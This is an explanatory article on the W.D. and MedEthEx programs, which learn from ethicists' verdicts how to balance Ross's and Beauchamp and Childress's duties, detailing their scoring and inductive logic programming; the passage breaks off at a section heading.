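# Learning to balance moral duties from ethicists' judgments: the W.D. and MedEthEx programs

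## Conflicting duties and the first program, W.D.

W.D. and MedEthEx are two computer programs that advise people on what to do when moral duties conflict. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Chris Armen, who taught in the mathematics and computer science department at Amherst College, developed them between 2004 and 2007. Each program takes numbers that record how far each possible action would satisfy or violate each of several duties, and it returns the action that ranks highest. The result depends on how much each duty counts against the others, such as how much a broken promise matters compared with a benefit to a stranger, or a patient's wishes compared with the patient's health. The team wanted the programs to learn this from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

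The work belongs to machine ethics, which studies how machines ought to behave towards their users and other machines, whereas computer ethics mostly studies what people do with computers. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) give three reasons for trying to make ethics computable. They wanted to prevent harm from increasingly autonomous machines, and they expected the attempt to make ethical theory more precise. They also hoped to solve the problem of how to decide what to do when a theory contains several duties and those duties conflict. They took this much older problem from the philosopher W.D. Ross, after whom the program W.D. is named.

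### Ross's seven duties

William David Ross (1877–1971), a British philosopher and translator of Aristotle, published his moral theory in *The Right and the Good* in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes the theory's most innovative element as the prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. Ross's own definition, reproduced in the lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties*, relies on the fact that one act can be of several kinds at once. An act that keeps a promise has a moral claim on the agent simply because it keeps a promise. It would be a "duty proper" if it were not also of some other morally significant kind, but whether it actually is one depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to. For example, driving on to meet a friend at the agreed hour keeps a promise,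 but it may also leave injured people at the roadside.

Ross developed this view in opposition to the "ideal utilitarianism" of his contemporary G. E. Moore, which has only one obligation. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross objected that Moore's theory unduly simplifies people's relations to one another, because it holds that a neighbour matters morally only as a possible beneficiary of one's action. Ross accepted that this relation matters, but noted that the neighbour may also be a creditor, spouse, child, friend, fellow countryman, or someone to whom one has made a promise. For Ross, each of these relations is the foundation of a prima facie duty.

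His list has seven entries. In the wording of Anderson and colleagues, slightly shortened, they are:

- fidelity: honour promises and live up to agreements that you have made voluntarily;
- reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done;
- gratitude: return favours;
- justice: treat people as they deserve, in light of their past behaviour and any rights they have;
- beneficence: bring about the most good;
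- nonmaleficence: cause the least harm;
- self-improvement: develop your own talents and abilities.

This is a much shortened version of Ross's view. His account of fidelity, which appears in *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a study of the values that AI models pick up, includes implicit promises. A person who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie in it, and an author who presents a book as history implicitly promises not to write fiction. Ross also accepted that others might change the list of duties, as the team later did.

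Anderson and colleagues see Ross's list of duties as combining the best of several simpler theories. Fidelity, reparation, gratitude and justice are Kantian in spirit. Self-improvement preserves what is right in ethical egoism by recognising that people have a special duty to themselves. Beneficence and nonmaleficence come from the utilitarian principle, which Ross split in two so that harm could count for more than benefit. The split accounts for the common intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. The theory as the team present it does not otherwise rank the duties.

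Two duties on Ross's list can conflict. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a road accident whose victims he could help. Fidelity favours driving on and beneficence favours stopping. Ross held that the act of benevolence becomes the duty when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, but he gave no measure of either and no method for the cases in between. *A Case of Value Pluralism*, a set of university teaching notes on Ross, treats this as modesty. It says that people may come to different conclusions and can never be absolutely sure, but that reflection and experience help, and that incomplete knowledge is no reason to act at random. Anderson and colleagues object that if intuition settles every conflict, a person can rationalise whatever he feels like doing by claiming that the duty on his side is the most important one in the dilemma.

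### Four tests of a theory

This objection rests on a general standard for ethical theories, for which the team cite a 1999 essay by Susan Anderson. The standard applies to action-based theories, which specify how to act in a dilemma. The team limited themselves to these because a machine can follow a principle about actions more readily than, for example, an ideal of character. A good action-based theory should be consistent, never implying that the same action in the same circumstances is both right and wrong. It should be complete, giving an answer in any ethical dilemma a person might face. It should also be practical, so that people can follow it. Finally, the actions it requires and forbids should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

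Anderson and colleagues argue that Ross's theory can fail all four tests if it lacks a decision procedure. It can be inconsistent, because one duty may make an action right while another makes the same action wrong. The theory then does not identify a correct action, so it is incomplete, and it is impractical because the agent still does not know what to do. Finally, it can conflict with intuition, because the agent can rationalise an action that ethicists and most other people would consider wrong.

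These four charges are not equally strong. Ross's own definition answers the charge of inconsistency. An act can be prima facie right because it keeps a promise and prima facie wrong because it abandons the injured. These are two features of the act, and a contradiction would arise only if Ross also claimed that the act was both right and wrong overall, which he does not. Incompleteness is much harder to deny, and the charge of impracticality follows from it. The complaint about intuition is about its misuse. A person who judges honestly and well may agree with the ethicists every time, but the theory provides no way to identify someone who judges badly or dishonestly. Arguably, the team needed only the charge of incompleteness, because a theory that leaves the hard cases to the agent's judgment gives a programmer nothing to program.

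The fourth test also judges a theory by expert opinion, so it can show that the theory matches that opinion but not that the opinion is right. The team's approach is close to that of Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are "the data of ethics", much as sense perceptions are the data of a natural science. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), which quotes Ross, objects that nobody can check whether ethicists' intuitions track valid principles without first identifying those principles in some other way, and that the Andersons do not indicate how to do so.

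Not everyone agrees that a moral theory needs several duties. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a reply to the Andersons, defends the view that an artificial agent may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, meaning to reach a level that is good enough rather than the highest possible. It argues that the Andersons beg the question when they praise Ross for allowing "needed exceptions" to simple rules, because calling an exception needed assumes that the single-duty theory gives the wrong answer in that case. This objection has some force against an argument that rests on intuition alone, but it does not help anyone who shares the intuitions, and the team believed that most ethicists do.

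### JEREMY, the utilitarian program

Before turning to Ross's theory, the team established that a program could compute the correct action in a moral dilemma, as Anderson and Anderson (2011) recall in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*. They chose hedonistic act utilitarianism for this because it already specifies how to calculate the right action. The theory, which Jeremy Bentham helped create, holds that an action is right when it is likely to produce the greatest net pleasure of all the actions open to the agent, counting everyone affected equally. If two actions tie, they are equally correct.

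JEREMY, the program that implements this theory, prompts the user to name an action and a person it affects. The user then roughly estimates how much pleasure or displeasure the person would experience, from very pleasurable (2) through somewhat pleasurable (1), neither (0) and somewhat displeasurable (–1) to very displeasurable (–2). The user also estimates whether that experience is very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user repeats this for every person and every action. JEREMY multiplies each amount by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action or actions with the highest total.

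In an invented example, the choice is between a surprise party and a quiet dinner for Ann and Ben. The party is not very likely to be very pleasurable for Ann (2 × 0.2 = 0.4) and very likely to be somewhat displeasurable for Ben (–1 × 0.8 = –0.8), for a total of –0.4. The dinner is somewhat likely to be somewhat pleasurable for each of them (1 × 0.5, twice), for a total of 1, so JEREMY would return the dinner.

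Later accounts often include duration in JEREMY's calculation. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the program as multiplying intensity, duration and probability. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) gives the same product as the way to implement the theory, citing the team's 2004 paper. The scoring that Anderson and colleagues report in 2006 has no separate entry for duration. They describe JEREMY as having "simplified input requirements", so the program most likely multiplied only intensity and probability, leaving out the duration term in the theory.

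The team thought that an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than people do, since it would calculate strictly and impartially and consider every possible action. Hedonistic act utilitarianism also passes three of their four tests, since it is consistent and complete and can be made practical. It fails the fourth, agreement with intuition, because, they point out, one can construct a case in which it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. On JEREMY's scale, if death counts as very displeasurable and survival as very pleasurable, and both are very likely, killing the one scores –1.6 for the victim and 8 for the five, a total of 6.4, while refraining scores –6.4. The total does not account for the fact that someone was killed as a means to save others. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* makes a similar point with a case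 in which humiliating one person may please everyone else, and the total does not reflect the unfairness.

To measure how far an action satisfies or violates a duty, the team combined the intensity and duration of the effect and the number of people affected into a single number, a method they kept from the utilitarian calculation.

### What W.D. did

W.D. gives each action a duty level for each of Ross's duties, rather than a single total of happiness as JEREMY did. A duty level is an integer, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. How the program used these levels is less certain, because the later literature contains two different accounts.

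According to Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, the user of the 2004 program entered the values for the duties, and the program chose the action with the highest weighted sum. That is, each duty *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, each action *a* has a level *d*ᵢ(*a*) on that duty, and the program computes

score(*a*) = *w*₁*d*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*d*₂(*a*) + … + *w*₇*d*₇(*a*)

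for every action and takes the largest. The teaching notes *A Case of Value Pluralism* suggest much the same remedy for Ross's silence, apparently as a classroom exercise: score each action from 0 to 10 on every duty, give the duties weights (100 per cent for nonmaleficence and 90 for reparation, for instance), and add.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) instead report in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that the team implemented W.D. through inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples of a relation. Such a program learns if-then rules for a relation called supersedes(A1, A2), which holds when action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. It then checks whether any of the rules applies to the pair of actions at hand, without computing a total.

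The difference matters most for training. In the example of the man on his way to lunch, keeping the appointment scores +1 on fidelity, since the promise is minor, and –2 on beneficence, while stopping to help scores –1 and +2. Suppose a program adds these scores using positive weights, *f* for fidelity and *b* for beneficence. Helping wins when 2*b* – *f* is greater than *f* – 2*b*, or when *f* is less than 2*b*. If the promise is grave, the fidelity scores become +2 and –2. If ethicists hold that the man should keep this promise, the program can agree with them only if *f* is greater than *b*. To match both verdicts, *f* must be between *b* and 2*b*, as it is when *f* is 3 and *b* is 2. Such a program learns by narrowing the range of permissible weights, and any change in a weight affects every other dilemma involving that duty. A program that learns rules can instead add a rule for the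 kind of case that caused the trouble and leave its other verdicts unchanged.

W.D. probably used both methods at different dates, first a weighted sum and then learned rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute the weighted sum to the 2004 paper. The turn to rules seems to have come a year later, in a paper that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005) lists in its contents as *Towards Machine Ethics: Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories*. In their 2006 conference paper on MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues say that they first proposed there that a program learn rules of this kind. In their 2006 journal article, they state that linear weights are not expressive enough to capture how duties relate to one another, citing their own earlier work. Two entries in the reference list appear to be swapped, so it is unclear whether they meant the paper on the two theories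 or a first paper on MedEthEx. Either would fit this dating, since both are from the autumn of 2005.

Dyoub and colleagues' description of W.D. fits this sequence if it concerns the later version, but their description of its successors does not fit. They say that MedEthEx and EthEl, a later program that reminds elderly patients to take their medication, use the weighted sum, and that all three systems learn the supersedes relation. The published rules of MedEthEx, however, contain no weights. Dyoub and colleagues seem to have applied a description of the early W.D. to the later programs.

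This sequence is an inference from later accounts rather than from the 2004 and 2005 papers, and it leaves unclear how the early version got its weights. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* says both W.D. and MedEthEx were trained on test cases with integer scores for each duty, which would suggest that ethicists' verdicts adjusted the weights roughly as in the lunch example. But it cites only one work for W.D. and does not distinguish versions. A programmer might equally have set the first weights by hand.

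Anderson and colleagues describe the training procedure much more clearly in 2006. In their general method, an ethicist types in a description of each action and estimates every affected duty in words, from "very satisfied" through "not involved" to "very violated". The ethicist then enters which action is intuitively correct, and the program stores the answer with the case and uses it to refine the rules it has learned so far. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, credits John Rawls with the idea of going back and forth between cases and principles. Anderson and colleagues did not return to fixed weights. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), which describes a machine that chooses its own actions by a principle of the same form, the duties need not be equal in weight or ranked in a weighted hierarchy, and the principle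 has to determine which duty is paramount in the context.

### From seven duties to four

Ross's seven duties can conflict in many ways, and they cover the whole of life. For the next program, the team chose a theory with a shorter list and a narrower subject. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, sets out four principles for medicine. Three of them, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, were already among Ross's duties. The fourth is respect for autonomy, the duty not to interfere with a person's informed and free decision. It reflects a shift in medicine away from a paternalistic relation between health workers and patients towards one in which the patient takes a more active part. Like Ross, Beauchamp and Childress did not supply a decision procedure, so the team still needed one.

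Anderson and colleagues give five reasons for choosing biomedical ethics. Four duties are more manageable than seven. Biomedical ethicists agree about the right action more often than ethicists in other applied fields do. Health workers are likely to have the information needed to judge whether a case involves a duty and how strongly. One member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. There was also a pressing need for advice, because new research was raising new dilemmas and a large generation was approaching old age. The agreement among ethicists matters most for the method. The program takes their verdict as the correct answer in each training case and, as the team acknowledge, can learn a principle only to the extent that the experts agree. A field with more consensus therefore provides more training cases, but it is also an easier test than ethics as a whole would be.

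The team also had practical reasons for building an adviser rather than a machine that acts on its own judgments. An adviser can serve a select group of people in a limited set of circumstances. Its user can supply the facts of the case, which an independent machine would have to gather itself. People would probably accept an adviser more easily because the decision stays with them, and where ethicists have not reached agreement, the program can leave the question to the user. This fits a little awkwardly with the demand that a good theory cover every dilemma, and it implies that the programs could not yet do so.

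### Chronology, 2004 to 2007

The first publication came in 2004, at an AAAI workshop on agent organisations in San Jose, California. The project's website, Machine Ethics, lists that year's work as "Jeremy" and has no separate entry for W.D. In the autumn of 2005 the AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics, and the two Andersons and Armen edited its papers. Their paper on the two action-based theories appeared there alongside work on a utilitarian robot, on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and on Asimov's laws of robotics. That autumn they also presented a first paper on MedEthEx at a companion symposium on AI in the care of the elderly.

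The team then presented MedEthEx in 2006 at IAAI, a conference on applications of artificial intelligence. The journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics in July and August of that year, which included the team's article on computing ethics. In the winter of 2007, Anderson and Anderson (2007) made the case for the field to the wider readership of *AI Magazine* in *Machine Ethics*. They urged AI researchers to respect ethicists' expertise and ethicists to appreciate that of AI researchers.

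## How a patient's refusal of treatment is turned into numbers

MedEthEx handles only one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The health worker must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. According to Anderson and colleagues, the choice is difficult because a health worker should not challenge a patient's autonomy unnecessarily, but may be concerned about why the patient is refusing. Respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence all bear on the choice. The team left out justice, the fourth of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, and hoped to add it later.

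The concern about the patient's reasons depends on a distinction between competence and full autonomy. A competent patient is able to make the decision, but may still refuse a drug because of a false rumour about it. The team call a decision fully autonomous if it meets three conditions. The patient must sufficiently understand the medical situation and the likely consequences of refusing treatment. The decision must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money. It must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints, which include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values that are likely to change over time.

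Much of the ethics of refusal is already settled. *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics* holds that patients with decision-making capacity have an ethical right to refuse any treatment, for any reason, provided that the refusal does not put others at risk. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) adds that the law protects this right and that other clinical dilemmas are often much more controversial. The dilemma in MedEthEx is fairly mild because the patient keeps this right. The patient's reasons affect only whether the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind, and the patient can still refuse after that.

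### What each level means

The program describes each action by three duty levels, one per duty. The team gave the levels specific meanings for this dilemma:

| Level | Respect for autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The health worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous | This action will likely prevent severe harm | This action will likely improve the patient's quality of life significantly |
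| +1 | The health worker follows the patient's wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous | This action will likely prevent some harm | This action will likely improve the patient's quality of life somewhat |
| 0 | Not used | This action will likely neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve the patient's quality of life |
| –1 | The health worker does not give way at once but tries again to change the patient's mind | This action will likely cause some harm that was preventable | The other action would likely have improved the patient's quality of life somewhat |
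| –2 | Not used | This action will likely cause severe harm that was preventable | The other action would likely have improved the patient's quality of life significantly |

Respect for autonomy takes only three of the five levels. The dilemma always involves this duty, which rules out 0, and never involves forced treatment, which rules out –2. Accepting the patient's refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores –1 in both cases, although it seems more disrespectful to question a well-considered decision than a misinformed one. The program can still distinguish the cases because it compares the two actions.

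A negative level for beneficence depends on what the other action would have achieved. Accepting a refusal may leave the patient no worse off than before, but it scores –1 if the treatment would have improved the patient's life somewhat. Trying again to change the patient's mind then scores +1, so a single judgment about the treatment determines both numbers.

That judgment is about the treatment, not the conversation. Trying again helps the patient only if the patient gives in, but in its examples the team scores it as having the full effect of the treatment. A patient who has refused medicine all his life and one who is wavering would get the same levels, even though another conversation is much more likely to help the wavering patient.

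The definitions for nonmaleficence use the word "cause" broadly. If a patient refuses an antibiotic, the infection does the damage, and the doctor who accepts the refusal only fails to prevent it. The team still count accepting the refusal as a violation of nonmaleficence, and they count preventing harm as satisfying the same duty. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* instead counts relieving, lessening or preventing harm as beneficence and reserves nonmaleficence for avoiding harm to the patient. A treatment that only prevents harm would then count toward beneficence, and nonmaleficence might stay at 0. This choice affects the program's advice, because the rule MedEthEx learned gives more weight to violations of nonmaleficence than to violations of beneficence.

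### The 18 possible cases

These definitions allow 18 cases, the number that Anderson and colleagues report. On autonomy, accepting the refusal scores +1 or +2 and trying again always scores –1, so this duty has two settings. Nonmaleficence has three, because the treatment may prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm. Trying again then scores 0, +1 or +2 respectively, and accepting scores 0, –1 or –2. Beneficence has three settings of the same kind, so the total is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

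In two of the 18 cases, the treatment would neither prevent harm nor improve the patient's life, so the duties do not conflict and there seems to be little reason to recommend the treatment. In the other 16, autonomy favours accepting the patient's refusal, while nonmaleficence, beneficence or both favour trying again to change the patient's mind.

None of the MedEthEx cases involves a treatment that does more harm than good, or whose harms must be weighed against its benefits. In the team's stories, a cancer patient refuses chemotherapy that would allow a few more months of life, "relatively pain free", and a patient with a large growth on his face refuses surgery that is "simple and safe". Many real patients refuse treatment because of its side effects and risks. METHAD, the advisory program that Meier and colleagues built on the same principles, has separate questions about how far a treatment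 might shorten the patient's life or reduce its quality, and how likely this is. A MedEthEx user would have to subtract such harms from the benefits mentally before choosing a level.

### From answers to a profile

The team built an interface so that health workers would not have to choose the numbers themselves. The user answers questions about the patient, and the interface converts the answers into duty levels using a finite-state automaton for each duty. A finite-state automaton is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, much like a flow chart. In MedEthEx, the starting and intermediate states are questions, and each answer determines the next state. A path ends in a duty level or a request for more information, so a user who does not know why a patient is refusing treatment may have to find out before getting advice.

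For autonomy, the questions cover the three conditions of a fully autonomous decision: understanding, freedom from external constraint and freedom from internal constraint. For nonmaleficence they cover the likely harm, and for beneficence the likely benefit. If each condition for autonomy is either met or not, there are eight possible combinations. Accepting the refusal gets a level of +2 for autonomy only when all three conditions are met. The other seven combinations all give +1, so a patient with one mistaken belief about a drug gets the same level as a patient who is misinformed, in pain and under pressure from relatives.

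In Philosophy Now, the Andersons describe a test case in which a patient refuses an antibiotic that is likely to prevent complications from his illness. The complications are not likely to be severe. His long-standing religious beliefs do not permit him to take medications, and he understands the consequences of refusing.

A health worker using the interface would report that the patient understands his situation. The description mentions no pressure from others or lack of money, so there is no external constraint. His beliefs are long-standing, so they are unlikely to change, and the Andersons do not treat them as an irrational fear. The decision is therefore fully autonomous, so accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy and trying again scores –1. Because the antibiotic would prevent some harm and bring some benefit, trying again scores +1 on each of the other two duties, and accepting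 the refusal scores –1 on each.

| Duty | Try Again | Accept | Accept minus Try Again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | –1 | +2 | +3 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | –1 | –2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | –1 | –2 |

The two middle columns are the profile of the case. The Andersons say that medical ethicists would accept this patient's decision. Simply adding the levels would give the opposite answer, since the total is 1 for trying again and 0 for accepting. To agree with the ethicists, the program needs to give autonomy more influence in this case.

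### Differentials and the 729 triples

The last column of the table gives the differential for each duty, which is the first action's level on that duty minus the second action's. It is positive if the duty favours the first action, negative if it favours the second, and 0 if it favours neither. With Accept as the first action, the test case becomes the triple (3, –2, –2), in the order autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence. With Try Again first, the triple is (–3, 2, 2). For this case, supersedes(Accept, Try Again) should hold and supersedes(Try Again, Accept) should not. The program learns its rule from such triples, each paired with a verdict.

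Since duty levels run from –2 to +2, a differential can take nine values, from –4 to +4. Three duties therefore allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 triples, which Anderson and colleagues picture as points in three-dimensional space. Every duty favours the first action as strongly as possible at the corner (4, 4, 4), and the second action as strongly as possible at the opposite corner, (–4, –4, –4).

The dilemma can produce only 36 of the 729 triples in this space. With Accept first, the autonomy differential is 2 or 3, and each of the other two is 0, –2 or –4. This gives 18 triples, and reversing the order of the actions gives 18 more. The remaining 693, about 95 per cent of the space, cannot arise from a patient's refusal as the team encode it, but they could arise in other dilemmas involving the same duties, such as one in which a doctor could force treatment on a patient. A rule about differentials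 can still give an answer for these triples, although they describe no case of the kind that the ethicists judged.

Differentials also discard some information. A differential of 2 may come from levels of +2 and 0, +1 and –1, or 0 and –2. For nonmaleficence, the first pair could describe a choice between preventing severe harm and making no difference, and the last a choice between making no difference and causing severe harm. Many people see an important moral difference between these choices, but a program that uses only differentials cannot distinguish them. This does not affect the 18 cases, because each has its own triple, from which one can recover the original levels. It would be a problem if the team extended the method to dilemmas with more varied profiles.

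### Judgments made before the program compares the actions

Before the program has a profile, the health worker must answer several difficult moral questions, including whether the patient is competent. The team drew their verdicts partly from *Deciding for Others* (1990), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The pages they cite are from a chapter on determining competence, and the team probably worked out for themselves how this bears on whether a doctor should accept a refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. *Capacity and the competent patient*, course notes on the book, explains that Buchanan and Brock treat competence as a threshold that a patient either meets or does not. The threshold rises with the risk of the patient's choice, so refusing life-sustaining treatment requires more capacity than agreeing to it. The notes describe setting the threshold as a value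 choice rather than a scientific one.

This complicates the separation of duties in MedEthEx. A health worker who follows Buchanan and Brock considers the threatened harm when deciding whether the patient is competent, and the same harm then counts again under nonmaleficence. It could count a third time if the health worker also requires a stricter standard of understanding before calling a more dangerous refusal fully autonomous.

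The judgment about internal constraint has the greatest effect on the test case. Suppose a different health worker considers the patient's religious objection an irrational fear. Accepting then scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2, and the triple changes from (3, –2, –2) to (2, –2, –2). Under the rule the program learned, this reverses the advice, and the health worker should try again. The disagreement between the two health workers is arguably the hardest part of the case, and the program cannot settle it because it receives only their conclusions.

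The case of the man with the growth on his face depends on a similar judgment. He has resigned himself to life as an outcast. His doctor is convinced that the refusal stems from depression, so accepting it scores +1 on autonomy. A doctor who saw the same resignation as a settled outlook would enter +2. The scores can differ because the levels for accepting a refusal are defined by what the health worker believes about the decision.

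Judgments about harm and benefit are less personal but still leave room for choice. The cancer patient refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. The team score his earlier death as some harm (–1), but in another case they score a probable death from a curable infection as severe harm (–2). This is reasonable if severity depends on how much life the patient loses, but the team do not specify this in their definitions. They also count the lost months twice, once as harm and once as a lost benefit. A finer scale would not remove the need to decide what counts as severe. In an example from *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025), a patient who refuses medication has a physical severity of 9 out of 10 and a mental risk of 8 out of 10, but the system still reduces these scores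 to "high risk" before experts' rules apply.

The levels also obscure differences in probability. Nearly every definition for nonmaleficence and beneficence contains the word "likely", so a treatment that will probably work can receive the same number as one that is almost certain to work. METHAD takes the size of an expected improvement and its likelihood as separate inputs. Its 20 inputs also include the patient's willingness to take risks and preference between a longer life and a better one. Patients who differ on these points might reasonably make different choices about the same treatment. MedEthEx has no separate inputs for these preferences, although a user could consider them when judging how much the treatment would improve the patient's life.

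Meier and colleagues recognised that too many complicated questions would overburden users and reduce the advantage of having a computer process the answers, while too few would produce advice too generic for real patients. MedEthEx is close to the simple end of this range. Because it has only three independent settings, one can list every case and check the learned rule against all of them, but the health worker must do most of the interpreting of a patient's situation.

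## How the program learns a rule from judged cases

For each case that an ethicist has judged, MedEthEx has three differentials and a verdict. From a few of these cases, it has to find a rule that also decides cases nobody has judged. Its method, inductive logic programming (ILP), dates from the early 1990s and was not developed for ethics. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, illustrate it with a family example. A learner knows that a grandfather is the father of someone's parent, that Henry is Jane's father, and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice, but does not know what a parent is. The learner is then told that Henry is the grandfather of John and Alice, and that John is not the grandfather of Henry. The learner can reasonably guess that a mother is a parent. Together with what the learner already knew, this guess explains the new facts, though they do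 not prove it.

### Clauses and coverage

An ILP program writes its guesses as Horn clauses. A Horn clause is an if-then rule with at most one statement in its "then" part, and the clauses MedEthEx learns have exactly one, supersedes(A1, A2). The "then" part, called the head, is true whenever all the conditions in the "if" part, called the body, are true. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give a small example in which a program has to learn who is happy. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy Lego, but Bob and Dave do not. Only Alice is happy, so she is the positive example and the other three are negative.

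A clause covers an example if the example meets all its conditions. "A person is happy if they are a Lego builder" covers Alice but also Bob, so it is inconsistent, meaning it covers a negative example. "A person is happy if they are an estate agent" does not cover Alice, so it is incomplete, meaning it fails to cover a positive example. "A person is happy if they are a Lego builder and enjoy Lego" covers Alice and nobody else, so it is complete and consistent.

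The program often needs more than one clause. If Dave were happy too, no simple combination of job and hobby would cover both him and Alice without covering someone unhappy, so the program would need a second clause for estate agents who do not enjoy Lego. A person would then count as happy if they met either clause, so the learned rule is an "or" of several "ands". The system in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) also outputs an "or" of "ands" that must fit every positive example and no negative one.

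Supersedes relates two actions, unlike happiness, which is a property of one person. ILP had handled such comparisons before. Cropper and Dumančić describe work from 1992 in which a program learned when one drug is more active than another. Its positive examples were pairs, such as drug 20 and drug 15, with the more active drug first, and its rules compared the drugs' chemical properties. MedEthEx compares two actions by their duty levels in much the same way.

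Many ILP systems tolerate a few errors because real examples are often noisy. Anderson and colleagues instead require a rule that is complete and consistent for all the training cases. One mistaken verdict can therefore change the rule. If ethicists gave opposite verdicts on two cases with the same differentials, no rule could satisfy both.

### Swapping the actions

An ethicist's verdict on a case gives the program two examples. If Accept is right, then supersedes(Accept, Try Again) is a positive example and supersedes(Try Again, Accept) is a negative one. Swapping the actions reverses every subtraction, so the negative example has the same three differentials with their signs changed. This works only if one action is definitely better, because if both were equally acceptable, neither order would be a positive example.

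The program needs negative examples to learn anything. MedEthEx starts from a clause with no conditions, an absurd rule under which every action supersedes every other. This rule is already complete, since it covers all the positive examples, and without negative examples to cover it would also be consistent, leaving nothing to correct. When there are negative examples, the program only has to add enough conditions to exclude them without losing any positive ones.

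Cropper and Dumančić call this a top-down search. A bottom-up search starts from rules that fit only the known examples and loosens them. The direction of the search can affect the advice on new cases. A bottom-up learner that loosens its rules very little might end up with little more than a list of the cases it has seen. A top-down learner that stops as early as possible narrows its rule only to exclude negative examples, so the rule still gives an answer in all other cases. Anderson and colleagues want the least specific principle that fits the cases so far, because it may be general enough to decide cases the program has not seen.

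### Why the team chose ILP

Anderson and colleagues say they chose ILP mainly because nobody knows how prima facie duties relate to one another. They ask whether the duties form a partial order (a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked), whether the relationship is transitive, and whether some subsets of duties behave differently from others. They thought fixed weights would settle these questions in advance, and they wanted a language that did not. They add that a program can automatically check a set of Horn clauses for consistency across all cases, and that logic makes it easier to state, consult and update common-sense background knowledge about the duties.

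These reasons are stronger for the larger project than for this dilemma. The health worker has only two options, and transitivity applies only to three or more. A few lines of code in any language could check all 729 possible triples. The background knowledge consists of subtracting two numbers and comparing the result with a threshold.

The training data are also too simple to need ILP. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, in *Induction of Logic Programs*, contrast ILP with methods that learn from a fixed list of attributes for each example, such as decision trees. ILP can do more, such as learn a recursive definition of list membership. A MedEthEx case is just three numbers and a verdict, so a simpler rule learner could have produced the same kind of clause.

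Using ILP still has practical advantages. It can learn from very few examples, sometimes only one, and the team had few. People can also read the rules and question them, which matters if a doctor is to rely on the advice. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies ILP for similar purposes in a tool that models, explains and learns legal decisions. The rules also need no translation before use. To advise on a new case, MedEthEx uses resolution, a standard method of automatic proof, to test whether *supersedes* holds.

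### The training cases

The team published two accounts of the training in 2006. The conference paper on MedEthEx uses five cases. The article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* uses four, with the same numbers as the last four in the conference paper.

In the case that appears only in the conference paper, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure him, but he refuses to take it because of an irrational fear of medication. The right action is to try again to persuade him.

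The journal article's cases are:

- **Religious refusal.** A patient with the same prospects refuses the antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should accept this. He will probably die, but his decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.
- **Rumour.** A patient has a virus that must run its course, and a drug could only relieve some of the symptoms. He refuses it because he has heard untrue rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but the doctor should accept it because so little is at stake.
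- **Chemotherapy.** The cancer patient who is convinced that he is free of the disease refuses treatment. The doctor should try again, since the patient will die sooner without it and might later regret losing the time.
- **Facial growth.** The man with the growth on his face refuses surgery, apparently out of depression. The doctor should try again because the operation could transform his life.

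The table lists the differentials in the journal article's order: nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. In the positive example, each differential is the right action's level minus the wrong action's level. The negative example is the same case with the actions swapped.

| Case | Number in conference paper | Number in journal | Right action | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
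| Irrational fear | 1 | – | Try Again | (4, 4, –2) | (–4, –4, 2) |
| Religious refusal | 2 | 1 | Accept | (–4, –4, 3) | (4, 4, –3) |
| Rumour | 3 | 2 | Accept | (0, –2, 2) | (0, 2, –2) |
| Chemotherapy | 4 | 3 | Try Again | (2, 2, –2) | (–2, –2, 2) |
| Facial growth | 5 | 4 | Try Again | (0, 4, –2) | (0, –4, 2) |

### The "favors" condition

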